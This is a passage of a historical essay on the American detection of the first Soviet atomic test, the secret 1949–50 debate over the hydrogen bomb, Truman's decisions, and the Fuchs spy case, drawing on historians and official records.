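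Truman said he believed in giving people the facts, but he wanted to wait. Britain had just devalued the pound, strikes were looming at home, and the United Nations General Assembly was in session in New York. He was also not certain the Soviets had a bomb. Acheson and the British Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, advised against an immediate announcement. Truman's press secretary, Charles Ross, told Savage that an announcement would dramatise the situation and that Americans had had about all the bad news they could stand.

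Within a day or so Truman had changed his mind. He reviewed the evidence with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 21 September, and on the 22nd he showed McMahon the panel's report and told him that the announcement would come the next day. According to Northrup and Rock, a telephone call interrupted a meeting about the timing on 23 September with news that a rumour of the test would be public within an hour. Truman had already chosen the day, though the rumour may have determined the hour. Burr, in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019), gives another motive, that the White House wanted to announce the test before the Kremlin could boast about it. The fear of a leak is better documented, and it also explains why Truman could not wait for a calmer month.

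The only news in the short statement that Ross handed to reporters was that the government had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the Soviet Union (Truman, in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, 1949). Truman reminded Americans that he had said in 1945 that other countries would catch up, and he called again for international control of atomic energy. He did not give the exact date or location, mention plutonium, or explain how the government knew. He also wrote of an "explosion" rather than a bomb, which Hewlett and Duncan think may reflect his remaining doubts.

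Truman added that the government had always taken the probability of a foreign bomb into account. The government had allowed for an eventual Soviet bomb, but not for one as early as 1949.

The British and Canadian governments made announcements at the same time. The press used the word "bomb" more freely than the President did. In *Russians Have Bomb* (1949), a newspaper report of the announcements, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* said that if there had been an atomic explosion in Russia, an atomic bomb had caused it.

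### Moscow's answer

The Soviet news agency TASS replied on 25 September without admitting to a test. It said that large-scale blasting for canals, mines, roads and hydroelectric stations across the country might have attracted attention abroad. It also said that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the atomic bomb since 1947, when the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared in a speech that the secret no longer existed. TASS saw no ground for alarm and said that the government still favoured a ban on atomic weapons, according to the press report *Russia and the Atomic Bomb* (1949). The CIA survey *Foreign Radio Reactions to the President's Statement About an Atomic Explosion* found that Radio Moscow carried the TASS text in more than forty transmissions and added nothing to it.

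Officials in Washington did not believe the claim about 1947. They told reporters that American instruments would have detected any earlier explosion (New Zealand Press Association, *Grave Doubts Held*, 1949). This overstated what the instruments could do, since there had been no routine surveillance for most of that period. The government did have one good piece of evidence from July 1948, when a Navy chemist sampled pond water in Alaska and found no fission products. Friedman and colleagues concluded from this that the Soviets had exploded no bomb in the atmosphere for several years.

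Burr, relying on Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, writes that Soviet leaders wanted to keep the test secret so as not to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work. They did not know that the Americans could detect a test, and Truman's announcement probably stunned them. Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that they had hinted at a bomb in 1947 because a hint might deter an American attack, but kept quiet once they had one because publicity might provoke an attack before they had built up a stockpile. Even at the end of 1951, they had only a handful of usable weapons.

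Neither historian quotes an order from Stalin to this effect, so the motive is partly an inference from how the government behaved. Ordinary Soviet secretiveness could account for the 25 days of silence. It accounts less well for the TASS statement, which admitted that the Soviet Union had the bomb but still hid the test, and dated the bomb back two years as though nothing had changed. That answer made sense if the aim was to give Washington no new reason to act. It failed, and the Soviet test became one of the arguments for the large military spending that Truman's advisers proposed in the policy paper NSC 68 the following April. Soviet spies at the British embassy in Washington told Moscow how the Americans had detected the test.

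### First reactions

The announcement caused less alarm than Truman's advisers had feared. Most newspapers reported it soberly, and many quoted General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Groves, who both said the news was not alarming. The Republican foreign-policy adviser John Foster Dulles told radio listeners not to panic. Europeans had more to worry about, because they had been counting on the American monopoly to protect them. Charles de Gaulle, then out of office, told a crowd in Bordeaux that the new Atlantic treaty would lose much of its value if both sides had the bomb. In Chicago, Harold Urey, Leo Szilard and another physicist said that the United States could no longer prevent an attack on Western Europe, and they proposed a common government for the North Atlantic nations. Urey, who had been complaining about spy scares three years earlier, now agreed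 with the other two that it was useless even to discuss atomic control with the Soviet Union.

Hardly anyone blamed spies. The CIA survey found that foreign broadcasters gave most of the credit to German scientists working for the Soviets. At the GAC's meeting in Washington, the chemist Glenn Seaborg took the test as proof that secrecy was futile, and Oppenheimer hoped it would lead to a more rational security policy. For only four months, people who believed that Soviet scientists had solved the problem themselves could reasonably argue for less secrecy on those grounds.

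The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was more shaken than the press. Webster and Oppenheimer briefed it on the morning of 23 September, just before the announcement, and a few of the members talked vaguely of military reprisals. When thunder shook the room, somebody said, "My God, that must be Number Two!" and the laughter broke the tension.

The following week the AEC offered the committee a faster version of its existing plans. The largest item was a $350 million addition to the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. Officials had been drafting this expansion before they knew of the test, but Hewlett and Duncan say the test gave them an impressive new argument for it. McMahon, who held that the country could never have enough atomic bombs, was not satisfied. His staff director, William Borden, called for a concerted effort to build a hydrogen bomb, and by the end of the month Strauss had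 done the same.

### The failed estimate

Congress also wanted to know why nobody had seen the test coming. In July 1948 the CIA had told Truman that the Soviets might conceivably test a bomb by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was "the most probable date". Its analysts repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the test, and again on 20 September. By then, their own director had told the President, eleven days earlier, that the radioactivity might come from an atomic explosion, and the Bush panel had reached its verdict the previous day. The most likely explanation for the September estimate is that so few people were allowed to know about the samples.

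Forecasters had little evidence. Gordin (2010), in a talk on his book, pointed out that Truman had abolished the wartime intelligence agency in September 1945 and that the CIA did not exist until two years later. Forecasters had two examples to reason from: the Americans, who had built a bomb in three and a half years, and the Germans, who had never built one. To place the Soviets between the two, they had to guess about Soviet engineers, Soviet uranium and the date the project had started. By 1949 most people said a Soviet bomb was five to ten years away, a compromise nobody had a particular reason for. Forecasters had also come to count the five years from whenever they were speaking.

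The CIA had one very good clue. Early in 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of highly purified calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and this much could have yielded 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts worked out that the Soviets seemed to be building two large plutonium reactors, but then decided that the programme could not be so big, because pre-war geological surveys showed too little Soviet uranium to supply it.

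In June 1947 analysts calculated that, in the worst case, the first Soviet bomb could not come before January 1950. That date was only four months too late, much closer than the estimate they preferred. Steury suggests that analysts trained as scientists trusted geological data over an informant's reports. On 29 September, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure" to estimate Soviet progress and blamed the reliance on geology.

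Hillenkoetter defended the agency in a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on 17 October. He said that its estimate had been wrong by only a few months and that "I don't think we were taken by surprise". This was roughly true of the earliest date the agency had thought possible, mid-1950, which was some ten months off. But McMahon then read out the date it had thought most probable, which was nearly four years off. Senator Millikin, who had been confident of American superiority in July, called the agency's forecast a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chester Holifield took the director's side, saying that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia like groceries.

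Edwin Johnson, a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked how the Soviets could "stumble on to the very best way to do this job" without help from somewhere. Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet scientists were very capable. A few weeks later Johnson let slip on television that the Soviet bomb had contained plutonium. This implied that the Americans had samples of its debris, and Truman reprimanded him.

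## The secret argument over the hydrogen bomb, October 1949 to January 1950

Six days before the Soviet test, the physicist Edward Teller listed subjects for a meeting at Los Alamos and put the hydrogen bomb last. Teller had supported the weapon more consistently than anyone else, but even he had stopped expecting a vigorous effort. He later counted only three senior physicists who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for eight months, two months and one month, according to Galison and Bernstein. Five months after the Soviet test, Truman ordered the AEC to find out whether the bomb could be built.

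### The push for a crash programme

Lewis Strauss put the proposal to his fellow AEC commissioners in writing on 5 October. He asked for "a quantum jump" in planning and, if necessary, as much talent and money as the first atomic bomb had taken. He also gave the memorandum to Senator McMahon and to the executive secretary of the National Security Council, who passed it to Truman. The President had probably never had to think seriously about the hydrogen bomb before.

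Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, came to the same idea independently. He had paid the weapon little attention until the Soviet test alarmed him. On 7 October he and his colleague Luis Alvarez went to Los Alamos, where Teller and three others told them the project had a good chance if there was plenty of tritium. Three days later Lawrence and Alvarez had lunch with McMahon in Washington. They told him that the Soviet Union was giving the hydrogen bomb top priority and might be ahead, and that for the first time they feared America could lose a war.

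Lawrence and Alvarez had inferred this, pointing out that Pyotr Kapitza, a leading Soviet physicist, was an authority on the light elements, and that a country unable to match the American output of atomic bombs had good reason to try for a bigger weapon. A week later McMahon wrote to the AEC that there was "reason to fear" a top-priority Soviet effort, and he called for an American one as urgent as the wartime project. Galison and Bernstein think his letter repeated what the physicists had told him. Teller meanwhile warned his colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Soviets demonstrated a hydrogen bomb first, "our situation will be hopeless".

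Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, disliked the idea of a hydrogen bomb. Alvarez recalled that when he and Lawrence called on him, Lilienthal turned his chair around and looked out of the window. The AEC asked the GAC for technical advice, but also asked whether the United States would use such a weapon if it had one, and whether one hydrogen bomb would be worth two, five or fifty of the existing bombs.

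### How the GAC made up its mind

Few of the GAC's members had firmly opposed the weapon before they met. Oppenheimer wrote on 21 October that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", although he thought it dangerous to treat the bomb as the way to save the country. Isidor Rabi, another physicist on the committee, had encouraged Lawrence and Alvarez. Glenn Seaborg, who was about to leave for Europe and would miss the meeting, wrote that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was the exception, and had told Oppenheimer that the bomb would be built "over my dead body".

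The other eight members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, spoke to them about the Soviet Union, and the physicist Hans Bethe spoke about the technical difficulties. General Bradley told them that the weapon's chief value would be "psychological". According to Lilienthal's diary, on the Saturday afternoon Conant flatly opposed the weapon on moral grounds. Oliver Buckley, who directed Bell Laboratories, saw no moral difference between one amount of destruction and several times that amount, and Conant replied that there were grades of morality. Rabi took the opposite side from Conant. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, thought that the country had to explore the weapon and could decide separately whether to use it.

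By Sunday all eight committee members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer, Rabi and others later credited Conant with leading the opposition, and Lilienthal told Conant that without him the committee might well have favoured the bomb. Nine days earlier Oppenheimer had hoped to see the weapon explored, but he now signed a statement that nobody should ever produce it.

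Galison and Bernstein show that such reversals were common, and reject the usual story of two fixed camps led by Teller and Oppenheimer. In June 1945 a panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton recommended work on the hydrogen bomb. That September, after Hiroshima, the same four advised against it, and Compton wrote that they would prefer defeat in war to a victory won with such a weapon. By early 1947, after the talks on international control had failed, Fermi was again urging work on it, and Oppenheimer went along uneasily. Compton supported it by 1948. In the autumn of 1949 Lawrence and Compton were for the bomb, and Oppenheimer and Fermi were against it.

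Bethe, by contrast, turned against the project, though Teller had been counting on him to join. He talked it over with the physicist Victor Weisskopf, and they agreed that after a war fought with hydrogen bombs, the world would not be worth preserving, even for the winner. Most of these men changed their minds when the political situation changed, while their technical knowledge changed much less. This makes it hard to believe the later suspicion that the bomb's opponents had acted out of long-standing disloyalty.

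### The technical doubts and the cost in plutonium

The General Advisory Committee (1949) supported further work on atomic bombs. In its report of 30 October, it recommended that the AEC study new plants for making fissile material, work harder on atomic bombs for battlefield use, and build a new reactor to supply neutrons. It strongly favoured the booster, an atomic bomb with a little deuterium and tritium added to make the fission more efficient. The AEC already planned to test one in 1951.

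The committee described a hydrogen bomb in which a fission bomb would ignite tritium, which would then ignite a much larger mass of deuterium. Nobody knew whether this would happen. Calculation could reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because the conditions inside the bomb were so extreme and lopsided. Only a full test could settle the matter, and it might take many tests to find a working design or show that none existed. The members still gave an "imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but the design they had described later proved unworkable.

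Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, drew attention to that estimate in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975). Critics had accused the committee, and Oppenheimer above all, of exaggerating the difficulties to strengthen a basically moral objection. York replied that, given what anyone knew in 1949, the estimate could hardly have been more positive.

Building hydrogen bombs would also leave less material for atomic bombs. A reactor can use each spare neutron to make one nucleus of either plutonium or tritium. A plutonium nucleus weighs about eighty times as much as a tritium nucleus, so making a gram of tritium means giving up roughly 80 grams of plutonium. In December, Lee DuBridge, a GAC member and the president of the California Institute of Technology, estimated that one hydrogen bomb would contain as much fissile material as four atomic bombs, and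 that making its tritium would take up reactor time that could have supplied plutonium for four more. If each of those four additional bombs used 6 kilograms of plutonium, as the Nagasaki bomb did, his estimate implies about 300 grams of tritium per hydrogen bomb.

DuBridge then compared this price of eight atomic bombs with what a hydrogen bomb would destroy. The area of destruction grows as the two-thirds power of the energy released, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys an area only 100 times as large:

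1,000^(2/3) = 100

DuBridge thought about thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one hydrogen bomb against any realistic target. If a hydrogen bomb took the resources for eight atomic bombs, the gain was nearly four to one, which he cut to two or three to one to allow for the extra time and effort. In October, the GAC could not say whether the hydrogen bomb would be cheaper or more expensive for the area it destroyed. DuBridge, a leading opponent of the weapon, accepted that it would be somewhat more economical, but he did not think the saving was worth having.

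### "Never be produced"

All eight members hoped that "by one means or another" the world could avoid the weapon, and agreed that it would be wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort at that moment. They disagreed about whether to renounce the weapon unconditionally.

Conant wrote the majority's statement, and Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Buckley, the metallurgist Cyril Smith and the engineer Hartley Rowe also signed it. They called the hydrogen bomb "in a totally different category" from the atomic bomb. The signers argued that an atomic bomb could be used against a military target, but that the only reason to build a much larger weapon was to devastate a vast area at once, and anyone who used it would be deciding to kill huge numbers of civilians. Because its power had no limit, they thought it "might become a weapon of genocide". They also worried about the radioactivity that even a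 few explosions would spread around the world.

The majority gave two answers to the objection that the Soviet Union might build the bomb anyway. The first was that by holding back, the United States would set an example and might limit "the totality of war". Oppenheimer put this more strongly over lunch that Saturday, telling Alvarez that the Soviets would build the bomb if the Americans did, and not otherwise. The second answer, which did not depend on Soviet restraint, was that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from developing their own, and that if they used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

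The second argument is much stronger, because it holds even if Stalin ignored the example. Most of the replies addressed the first. Acheson, the Secretary of State, listened to Oppenheimer and afterwards asked an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. His objection was reasonable, but it didn't address whether the United States needed hydrogen bombs to deter an enemy who had them.

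### Fermi and Rabi's pledge, and whether anyone could have checked it

Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon in even harsher terms than the majority, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they made American restraint conditional. They wanted the President to say publicly that starting such a programme was wrong and invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build hydrogen bombs. The pledge would have needed neither inspectors on Soviet soil nor an international authority, the two issues over which the 1946 talks had failed.

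The pledge relied on test detection. If a hydrogen bomb could not be trusted without a test, a country that wanted a usable weapon would have to break the pledge in a way others could detect. The detection system had just picked up a 20-kiloton explosion deep inside the Soviet Union, and a hydrogen bomb would be at least a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In November all five AEC commissioners, including the two who favoured the weapon, assumed that the United States would probably detect the first Soviet test.

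The Soviets could have done the calculations, made the tritium and built the device in secret, and the Americans would have learned of the breach only when the device exploded. Fermi and Rabi claimed only that outsiders would very probably detect "an advanced stage of development leading to a test". Their pledge could have ruled out a tested secret arsenal, but not a head start of months or years. They also did not say whether the pledge covered a booster, which burned some fusion fuel and which their own committee wanted to test.

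The importance of a head start depended on what atomic bombs could do in the meantime. Fermi and Rabi, like the majority, thought the existing stockpile was an adequate means of retaliation. York later tried to estimate the risk by supposing that the United States had held back while the Soviet Union went ahead. In his worst plausible case, the Americans began a crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953, which was partly thermonuclear, and still exploded a true hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. The Soviets in fact tested theirs in November 1955. A few months either way would have made little difference, because building a large number of weapons takes years after the first successful test. York also noted that the Americans had a 500-kiloton fission bomb by 1952.

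York knew how both programmes had turned out, which nobody could have known in 1949. In The New York Review of Books in 1982, McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, found the technical case persuasive but not the political one. He argued that any president who renounced the bomb alone would have suffered heavy political damage if the Soviets had then seemed to get it first. This argument favours a mutual agreement over unilateral renunciation, and Bundy thought the real missed opportunity was a ban on thermonuclear tests, which either side could have checked from outside the other's territory. It is unknown whether Stalin would have agreed to a ban, though Bundy found no sign that the Soviet government ever hesitated over building the weapon.

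### The replies

The AEC's commissioners sent Truman their own advice on 9 November in a joint memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). They agreed that the bomb would probably take at least three years, that the Soviets could develop one in about the same time, and that building it might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956. They also agreed that a ship could carry a larger bomb than an aircraft, so the weapon might favour the Soviet Union over the United States, which had large coastal cities.

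They reached opposite conclusions from these premises. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, the author of the Smyth Report, advised against developing the bomb "at this time". Lilienthal argued that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their military problems, and that a bigger bomb would prolong the illusion. Smyth wanted new negotiations on atomic energy, without the threat of an American hydrogen bomb. He also observed that a decision not to build the bomb was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

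Gordon Dean and Strauss also wanted negotiations, but before any renunciation of the bomb. They proposed that Truman secretly approach the Soviets about controlling all weapons of mass destruction, and develop the bomb if the approach failed or seemed unlikely to succeed soon. Dean thought that renouncing it first might give the Soviet Union a monopoly and would shake Western Europe's confidence. The two sides differed little on the facts, as a written exchange between Strauss and Smyth from about this time shows. Strauss asked whether the Soviets were capable of building the bomb and whether they might try, and Smyth answered yes to both. When Strauss asked whether the United States could do without it, Smyth wrote, "I don't know."

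McMahon did know. With William Borden's help he sent Truman a 5,000-word letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, which attacked the moral distinction on which the GAC had relied. He asked why one hydrogen bomb was immoral if 143 atomic bombs, which together could lay waste the same area of 1,000 square miles, were acceptable. DuBridge answered in a December letter to Lilienthal that if the country's moral position was already bad, it was better to improve it than to make it worse. As an alternative, McMahon in mid-November favoured some form of ultimatum, under which the United States might attack the Soviet Union if it tried to develop the hydrogen bomb.

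In a memorandum of 23 November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to possess a hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They called it an "imperative necessity" to find out whether the weapon was feasible, but did not ask for a crash programme. They thought the bomb might deter war and would give planners more flexibility if war came. In their view, these considerations decisively outweighed any "social, psychological and moral objections".

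They also didn't explain why a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable when the United States would still have its atomic bombs. Robert LeBaron, the Pentagon official who dealt with the AEC, admitted that month that military analysts had not yet thought deeply about how they would use the weapon. He expected the uses to occur to them once it existed. In a second paper, on 13 January 1950, the Joint Chiefs argued that the bomb would strengthen American diplomacy and reassure allies. They estimated that developing a single weapon to establish feasibility would cost 100 to 200 million dollars. They denied any intention of destroying large cities for their own sake. They wrote that war itself was immoral and that it was "folly to argue whether one weapon is more immoral than another".

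Two days after the Joint Chiefs' first memorandum, Strauss (1949), in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, recommended going ahead at the highest priority. He wrote that the United States had to be "as completely armed as any possible enemy", and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. He no longer mentioned a secret approach to Moscow. He corrected the memorandum's worry that about ten explosions might dangerously pollute the atmosphere; new studies put the number at many hundreds. He also quoted the 1945 panel's recommendation to study fusion against those of its members who now sat on the GAC.

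Strauss's most careful argument was that the Kremlin would not believe an American announcement renouncing the hydrogen bomb, and that if the United States later changed its mind during a crisis, the reversal would look like a declaration of hostile intent. Smyth had assumed that a refusal was easy to reverse. Strauss had found a reason why reversing it might be hard diplomatically, even though it would be easy in the laboratory.

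The GAC met again in early December, and none of its members changed his view. Galison and Bernstein place the peak of the opposition at this point, when the committee, three of the five commissioners and several of the country's best-known physicists all opposed the weapon. But the GAC's members had gone home after their October meeting and left the lobbying in Washington largely to the weapon's supporters, which Rabi later regretted.

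### The leaks

Almost nobody outside the government knew about the argument. The first leak came from Senator Edwin Johnson, on a television programme on 1 November. He was denouncing people who wanted to give atomic secrets to the Russians, and as an example he described what he called "the thing that's top secret", according to The Spectator (1950). Officials hoped that nobody had noticed, and nobody did for more than two weeks, until the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 18 November.

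Truman ordered government employees and scientific advisers not to discuss the hydrogen bomb in public. His commissioners had told him that public discussion was unavoidable and desirable, that the general principles were too well known for discussion to give anything away, and that without a presidential statement there would be leaks and inflammatory talk. The Joint Chiefs considered any decision on the weapon a military secret of the highest classification.

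Secrecy also limited what Truman's advisers knew. Acheson asked Kennan for advice on the hydrogen bomb, and Kennan advised against it, but Bundy points out that Kennan never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had or how powerful they were. He therefore could not have judged whether the stockpile was enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb, the question on which the GAC's case depended.

In January the newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop wrote about the deliberations, and then James Reston did so in the *New York Times*. Truman called the Alsops "lying scoundrels". The AEC recommended an FBI investigation of the leaks, while McMahon blamed the AEC for them. Politicians began to press for the bomb in public, among them Bernard Baruch and Tom Connally, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Harold Urey warned that if only the Soviets had the bomb, they would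 probably demand surrender. The GAC's members had the best-informed case against the weapon, but they could not reply without breaking the President's order. McMahon told Truman on 18 January that at least one Democrat on his committee was threatening to speak out in Congress unless the President approved the project.

### The Special Committee and the seven-minute meeting

On 19 November, Truman had asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, to advise him as a Special Committee. Johnson was for the bomb and Lilienthal against, so Acheson's view would decide the outcome. The committee met on 22 December, but the meeting went so badly that Acheson didn't hold another until the end of January and dealt with the other two men separately instead. The committee's staff made slow progress, partly because the AEC's representatives kept asking what the military would use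 the weapon for and the Pentagon took a long time to answer.

No one on the staff studied the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed. Bundy found no record that anybody asked them to explain it further, and they did not press it. Oppenheimer understood it well enough, but he warned Kennan that any arms control plan looser than the American proposal of 1946 would provoke too much argument to win approval in time. The officials who might have taken up the pledge had seen the Soviets reject the 1946 proposal, which several had helped to write. Truman therefore chose between building the bomb and renouncing it unilaterally.

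By 19 January Truman was leaning towards building the hydrogen bomb. He let Acheson know that day that the Joint Chiefs' second paper made good sense to him and that he wanted a report soon. Opposition within the Atomic Energy Commission was also weakening. On 27 January Smyth implied to the Joint Committee that he might now support the weapon, and Pike said he did not know what his own views were. Of the five commissioners, only Lilienthal was still firmly against it.

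The Special Committee met for the second and last time on the morning of 31 January. Acheson had drafted a recommendation to go ahead at least as far as a test. His draft said that the President was deferring any decision on production, but he removed the passage when Johnson objected. He also recommended a general review of foreign and military policy to satisfy Lilienthal, who had hoped that such a review would come first and delay the bomb. It would now proceed alongside the work. Lilienthal recorded in his diary that Johnson felt "the heat was on in the Congress" and that every hour counted. Johnson had an appointment with Truman at half past twelve and proposed that they deliver the report then, and Lilienthal signed it despite his misgivings.

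They were with the President for seven minutes. Lilienthal began to explain his reservations, and Truman cut him short. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who was probably repeating what Acheson told him, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" All three nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice. The GAC's majority had argued that the United States could choose not to build the hydrogen bomb even if the Russians were able to build one.

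### What Truman ordered

The first of the three things Truman approved on 31 January was technical work. In his letter to Lilienthal (1950), in the *President's Secretary's Files*, he directed the AEC to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible, and left the AEC and the Defense Department to settle the scale and pace of the work together. According to a later memorandum by Foster, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the Defense Department was to work at the same time on the bomb's non-nuclear parts and a way to carry it. Truman neither ordered the production of hydrogen bombs nor said that he was postponing that decision. Klaus Fuchs's confession played no documented part in the order, since Truman learned of it the next day.

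The second was the policy review that Lilienthal had wanted. Truman told the Secretaries of State and Defense to re-examine the country's "objectives in peace and war" in light of the Soviet atomic bomb and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb. The review produced the National Security Council paper *NSC 68*, which opens by quoting this instruction.

The third was a public announcement, which Truman made the same day. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), he said he had told the AEC to "continue" developing every kind of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal had suggested that word to show that the AEC had not been neglecting the subject. Truman said the work would go on until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He did not mention the review, or that he had ordered only a study of feasibility. The *New York Times* headline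 the next morning was "Truman Orders Hydrogen Bomb Built".

Many members of the House of Representatives cheered the announcement. In a Gallup poll taken in the days just before and after it, 73 per cent supported trying to build the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it, though about half would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. In his letter to Lilienthal, Truman also forbade the release of any more official information about the weapon without his approval. Lilienthal took the news to the GAC on the afternoon of the announcement. He wrote that it was "like a funeral party", especially when he told them they were all gagged. Some members asked whether they should resign, and he persuaded them to stay.

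## The arrest of Klaus Fuchs and the order for an all-out programme, February and March 1950

In September 1949, while chemists were dating the debris from Joe-1, American investigators told the British that a 1944 Soviet cable pointed to a British scientist. For the next four months, most people credited the bomb to Soviet physicists or captured Germans. Only a few officials, mainly in the FBI and MI5, Britain's security service, had reason to suspect that espionage had helped.

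### How Venona led to a confession

The Venona codebreakers had partly read the cable. Soviet clerks turned each message into digits with a codebook, then added random digits from a pad that only the sender and the receiver held. Nobody can break such a cipher if the clerks use each page of the pad only once. But in 1942 the Soviet manufacturers printed many pages twice. When American codebreakers found two messages enciphered with the same page, they could cancel out the random digits and start working out the code underneath. The work took years, and they recovered only fragments of many messages.

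One message sent from New York to Moscow in June 1944 concerned a paper on gaseous diffusion from an agent code-named "Rest". Fuchs had written the paper. Investigators also considered Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had brought Fuchs into atomic research in Birmingham, but other details, including a sister in the United States, fitted Fuchs better. By 1949 Fuchs was head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment. He had joined the German Communist Party as a student in 1932 and fled to England after Hitler took power. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, write that he made no secret of his communist activities in England, which were not unusual among students at the time.

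MI5 could not use the cable in court because it identified the agent only by a code name, and producing it would have revealed that the Americans were reading Soviet messages. MI5 tapped Fuchs's telephone, opened his post and followed him, but found nothing to charge him with, so a prosecution depended on a confession. In October, Fuchs told Harwell's security officer that his father was taking a post at Leipzig, in the Soviet zone of Germany, which gave MI5 a reason to question Fuchs about his family without mentioning Venona.

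William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, first interviewed Fuchs on 21 December. Skardon let him talk about his life, then accused him of passing information to the Soviets in New York. Fuchs denied it then and at two further meetings. Skardon stayed friendly, and Fuchs seems to have come to believe that he could keep his work at Harwell if he cleared the matter up. He confessed on 24 January.

Police arrested Fuchs on 2 February, and on 1 March he pleaded guilty in a trial that lasted less than an hour and a half. The judge sentenced him to fourteen years, which was the maximum because the Soviet Union had not been an enemy when he helped it. Because he pleaded guilty, the prosecution never had to explain how MI5 had found him. He served nine years and then moved to East Germany.

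### From the confession to the March order

Truman issued his two orders on the hydrogen bomb within six weeks of each other, and the Fuchs case became public between them. Much of what happened in those weeks was secret.

| Date in 1950 | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Fuchs confesses to Skardon | No |
| 27 January | Fuchs signs a written confession at the War Office in London | No |
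| 30 January | Fuchs tells a British atomic official what technical information he passed on | No |
| 31 January | Truman orders a study of whether a hydrogen bomb is feasible | Partly |
| 1 February | Truman learns about Fuchs | No |
| 2 February | British police arrest Fuchs | The next day |
| 3 February | Fuchs appears in court, and the AEC issues a statement | Yes |
| 16 February | General Herbert Loper completes a memorandum on Soviet atomic strength | No |
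| 24 February | Secretary of Defense Johnson asks Truman for all-out development | No |
| 28 February | Truman discusses the request with Johnson and recalls the Special Committee | No |
| 1 March | A London court sentences Fuchs | Yes |
| 1 March | A working group of the Special Committee starts on its report | No |
| 9 March | The working group submits the report | No |
| 10 March | Truman approves the all-out programme | No |
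| 10 March | McMahon says that Fuchs gave the Soviets information on the hydrogen bomb | Yes |

### Fuchs and the January order

Because Fuchs signed his confession four days before Truman's first order, several later accounts connect the two. Time's chronology *The H-Bomb Delay* describes the Special Committee "tensely" discussing on 31 January whether the Russians, briefed by Fuchs, had a head start. Herbert York wrote that all three committee members knew about Fuchs that day.

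News of Fuchs's confession reached Washington on 27 January, according to *The Formative Years, 1947-1950*, the official history from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The history quotes Gordon Arneson, Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who later wrote that the Fuchs matter was "in the back of everyone's mind" on 31 January but did not dominate.

Galison and Bernstein reject York's claim because they find no evidence for it from the time and a good deal against it. The most telling evidence is Lilienthal's diary entry for 2 February, the day Strauss told him about Fuchs. He wrote, "The roof fell in today", and called the news "a world catastrophe". He had met Acheson and Johnson for nearly two hours two days earlier, and if they had discussed Fuchs then, the news could not have shocked him like this. Acheson, Johnson or their staff may still have heard something privately, and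 Arneson may have remembered his own state of mind correctly. But "everyone" cannot have included Lilienthal, and Truman did not learn of the case until the day after he gave the order.

Any official who did know about Fuchs had already made up his mind. Johnson and the Joint Chiefs had pressed for work on the weapon since the autumn, and Truman was leaning towards it by 19 January. In a 1989 interview for the Truman Library, Arneson said that he, Acheson and two other State Department officials had not needed to persuade one another, because none of them saw any real choice. He thought Acheson was the most flexible of the four, because Acheson had talked at length with Conant, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal before rejecting their advice.

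The pace of the work is further evidence that Fuchs had little influence on the January order. Truman wanted a faster programme that would not need enormous new spending or take many people away from other work. The Joint Chiefs saw no reason for a crash effort, and the AEC estimated that establishing feasibility alone would take at least three years. After the Joint Chiefs learned about Fuchs in February, they asked for a much larger effort.

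The first officials to use the case used it to support a decision Truman had already made. Strauss told J. Edgar Hoover, director of the FBI, that the case would "very much reinforce the hands of the President" and make other physicists careful about what they said in public. The AEC's commissioners did not want to connect Fuchs with the hydrogen bomb, and their statement of 3 February mentioned only that he had worked at Los Alamos, but newspapers made the connection at once. Senator Millard Tydings, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said publicly that Fuchs might have saved the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme a year or more.

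### The 1946 conference and the fear of a Soviet lead

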